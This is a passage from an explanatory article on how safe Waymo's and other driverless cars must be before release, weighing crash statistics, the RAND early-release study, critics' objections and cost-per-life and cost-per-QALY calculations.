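| 3 | 711 |

With two deaths in 271 million miles, Waymo's true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from a twelfth of the human rate to almost two and a half times it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical finding on deaths. At its spring pace it would reach the target of 578 million miles around the end of 2027, or sooner with a bigger fleet, but another death would change the target again.

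The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. The San Francisco crash involved six cars. The national figures count one death in such a crash against the miles driven by all six, but this comparison counts it against Waymo's miles alone.

Injuries are common enough to show much sooner whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show this. If the cars injured people 20 per cent less often than human drivers, they would need to drive about 161 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. Waymo's cars have driven further than that, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so chance can't explain the difference.

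Simulation offers some evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But crashes caused by people can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make, such as driving into road works that most people would avoid.

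*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on an engineering mailing list, points out that how much a safe record proves also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a car's death rate is either a fifth of the human rate or twice it, and the car then drives 100 million miles without a death. If earlier tests had left a 10 per cent chance that the car had the higher rate, that chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. If they had left a 50 per cent chance, it falls to about 12 per cent. A company that tests well before release therefore needs fewer safe miles afterwards to reach the same confidence.

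### The case for releasing early

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves argued against waiting until driverless cars seem nearly perfect, which a regulator might prefer to do if nobody can prove a car safe before release. They compared releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer, under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve.

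RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before release |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

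Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the futures, and in the long term in all of them.

How soon driverless cars become both common and very safe matters far more than how safe they are when first released, because almost all the benefit comes after they reach that point. Suppose a country would have 40,000 road deaths a year without driverless cars. Cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers and drive 5 per cent of the miles would save 200 lives a year, while cars that are 90 per cent safer and drive 80 per cent of the miles would save 28,800.

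Users of the model supply assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths, as RAND explains in its documentation. Waymo cites the study in support of releasing cars before they are perfect, a policy that suits its business. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, when the study came out, though RAND says this did not influence the study.

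### Do its assumptions hold?

Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster once they are in wide use. They found that waiting could do about as well only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which they thought implausible, but something close to that has since happened. Over Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, insurers received 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims, compared with about four expected. A small fleet had evidently become much more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers, at least on the mild-weather streets where it drove. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes then stayed at 82 per cent as its total mileage grew from 170 million to 271 million.

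Waymo still learned things after release that it had not learned in testing, such as how its cars behave around freeway lane closures. But it needed only a few thousand cars to learn that. A gradual release may therefore provide much of the learning while exposing fewer people to the mistakes. It also means few lives are lost at first, because a new kind of car drives only a small share of the miles in its early years.

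The study's main figures also leave out the possibility that a terrible crash turns the public against the cars. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and thought the best time for release was probably somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose early release carries a risk that governments ban the cars until 2070, so that they save nobody, while late release carries no such risk. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a ban was above 47 per cent:

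1 − 580,000 ÷ 1,100,000 = 0.47

So far, backlash has damaged individual companies more than it has damaged the technology. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public two and a half years after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, and it kept growing after Cruise lost its permits. Waiting for safer cars doesn't remove the risk of backlash. In the example above, cars that are 90 per cent safer would still be involved in about 3,200 deaths a year, any of which might cause outrage.

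A total of lives saved also doesn't show who is at risk. If a city's road deaths fell from 100 to 90 but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, the total would improve while people who never chose to ride in a driverless car became less safe. Waymo's record shows no such shift. Its cars have had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists. But nobody has a comparable figure for people working on freeways or children getting off school buses, the groups that Waymo's best-known faults endanger.

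The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents a related objection. A drug company can't excuse a death in a clinical trial by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. Trial patients have also agreed to take part, unlike pedestrians. But pedestrians haven't agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and keeping safer cars off the road exposes them to more drunk drivers. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

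### Safer than whom?

Most comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. A car that only matched that average would be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

Comparing Waymo with people in recent cars is stricter than comparing it with all drivers, but it makes surprisingly little difference to the company's insurance record. Waymo's property damage claims were 86 per cent lower than for people in recent cars and 88 per cent lower than for all drivers. Its injury claims were 90 and 92 per cent lower. A comparison with professional drivers might make more difference. A report on New York concluded that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the hired cars they would replace, though Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, rejects that conclusion. Professional drivers are still the right comparison for a robotaxi that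 mainly replaces taxis, but there is little public data on their crashes per mile.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a phrase close to the one British courts use to judge careless driving. This standard excludes drunk drivers from the comparison, but it also raises the question of what a careful person would have done in a particular crash.

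In most Waymo crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, somebody else runs into the Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 such crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind in 48 of them, and somebody ran into it from a different direction in another 24. The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports to the federal regulator, so they may be biased in its favor.

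Waymo's mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing error sent one of its cars onto a freeway it was not ready to use, and it stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV going around the stopped car hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo car, but a careful driver would not have stopped there.

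MIT researcher Bryan Reimer wants a higher standard for a service that plans to expand. He told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers because people expect robots to do better. If one order of magnitude means a tenth as many crashes, Waymo meets the standard for serious injuries, with about 19 times fewer than expected, but not for all injuries, with 5.6 times fewer. Reimer may be right about what the public will demand, but holding back a car that is only five times safer would mean more injuries in the meantime.

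### Can a good average excuse a bad habit?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, rejects using averages to excuse particular kinds of dangerous driving. He considers Waymo's safety claims overstated and says it will take years to learn the net effect on safety. Meanwhile, society will judge robotaxis one incident at a time, especially when they endanger schoolchildren. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* similarly brings law and ethics into a decision that engineers often base on total risk.

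People already apply this rule to each other. A driver who passes a stopped school bus can't avoid a fine by pointing to 20 years without a crash.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that self-driving cars make mistakes people would not, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where police have drawn their guns. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often each kind of mistake happens, and that Waymo's cars endanger people 80 to 90 per cent less often than human drivers do, by a wide range of measures.

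The reply is a convincing reason to choose Waymo's cars over human drivers, but a much weaker reason to leave a known fault in place. If a company can, at a reasonable cost, stop its cars from passing school buses, it should do so, however few people the cars injure elsewhere. Koopman's argument therefore supports requiring repairs and restricting the cars where a fault is dangerous, as California did on freeways. It gives less support to taking them off every street, because people would then ride with human drivers, who are more dangerous.

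### What is extra safety worth?

Any standard short of perfection allows some deaths, and economists try to make that choice explicit by putting a price on risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. The US Department of Transportation now uses a figure of about $13 million, roughly twice what it used in 2010.

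If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80 per cent, which remains unproved, the lives saved would be worth about 11 cents per mile driven:

0.8 × 1.09 deaths ÷ 100 million miles × $13 million ≈ $0.11

Fewer injuries might add 9 cents, based on the average crash costs in *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* (Freedman, Kim and Muennig, 2018). Because nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven empty, the total of 20 cents per mile driven comes to about 38 cents per passenger mile. That is a substantial public benefit, but only about an eighth of the assumed $3.08 cost of the ride.

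Freedman and colleagues measured health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year with a serious injury counts as less. They divided the extra lifetime cost of a self-driving car by the extra QALYs it gave its driver:

($425,757 − $286,146) ÷ 0.10 = about $1.4 million per QALY

One study took $140,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as the most that society should pay, and a private self-driving car cost ten times that. The study projected that the cost per QALY would fall to about $174,000 within five years as the technology got cheaper. In a taxi, the same technology improved health and saved about $122,000 over the vehicle's life, mainly because there was no driver to pay.

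Their safety data were limited to 14 crashes over 2.1 million miles, all with an engineer in the car, and they estimated deaths from the speed of those collisions. Their costs are also out of date. At $140,000 per QALY, a gain of 0.10 QALYs justifies spending $14,000 more on a car. Waymo's Ojai costs about $87,000 more than the similar car it is based on, so it would still be poor value for a private owner. Waymo's reported target of less than $20,000 for the equipment would bring the extra cost close to that limit. Tesla's $299 monthly fee for the Cybercab's software would add up to $14,000 in just under four years.

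The time a driverless car frees for its driver could matter more than its safety. The study valued that time at $1,657 a year, but at 60 cents a mile, the value used earlier to compare robotaxis with private cars, it is worth $8,400 a year to someone who drives 14,000 miles. That is more than twice Tesla's yearly fee and would cover $20,000 of equipment in about two and a half years. Covering the Ojai's current extra cost of $87,000 would take more than ten years.

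Newer figures weaken the study's result for taxis. The study counted the costs of the vehicle, its upkeep and the human driver's pay, but apparently not those of remote staff or depots. With those included, the Jaguar costs more per passenger mile than paying a human driver, and the Ojai costs about the same. The Cybercab, at an estimated $2.04, would cost less than a human driver if Tesla can keep its cars as busy as Waymo's.

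### One car, several verdicts

| Standard | Waymo on city streets | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than the average driver | Ready | Unknown, because the human baseline excludes freeways |
| As good as a careful and competent driver | Ready in most situations, but doubtful near school buses | Not ready near road works |
| A tenth of the average driver's injury crashes | Not ready | Unknown |
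| Proof of fewer deaths, with 95% confidence | Not ready | Not ready |

Whether a driverless car passes a safety test also depends on the measure and the city. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes up to the end of 2024 was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. A rule that required a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers in every city would have kept Waymo out of Austin, although its injury record there has since been very good.

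The safety standard also helps determine whether a company faces a technical or an economic obstacle. If robotaxis only have to be safer than the average driver, Waymo has solved driving on mild-weather city streets, and cost and permits keep it out of the next such city. If they must have a tenth as many injury crashes as the average driver, the obstacle on those same streets is technical, because no company has shown that it can meet that standard.

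Better software might not be enough to meet that stricter standard. The standard would allow Waymo 102 injury crashes over the distance in which it had about 180. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of those roughly 180, and judging by Understanding AI's review, in nearly all of them another vehicle ran into Waymo's car. Waymo could prevent some by braking more gently or stopping in better places. If it prevented none, it would have to cut its other injury crashes from about 92 to 14.
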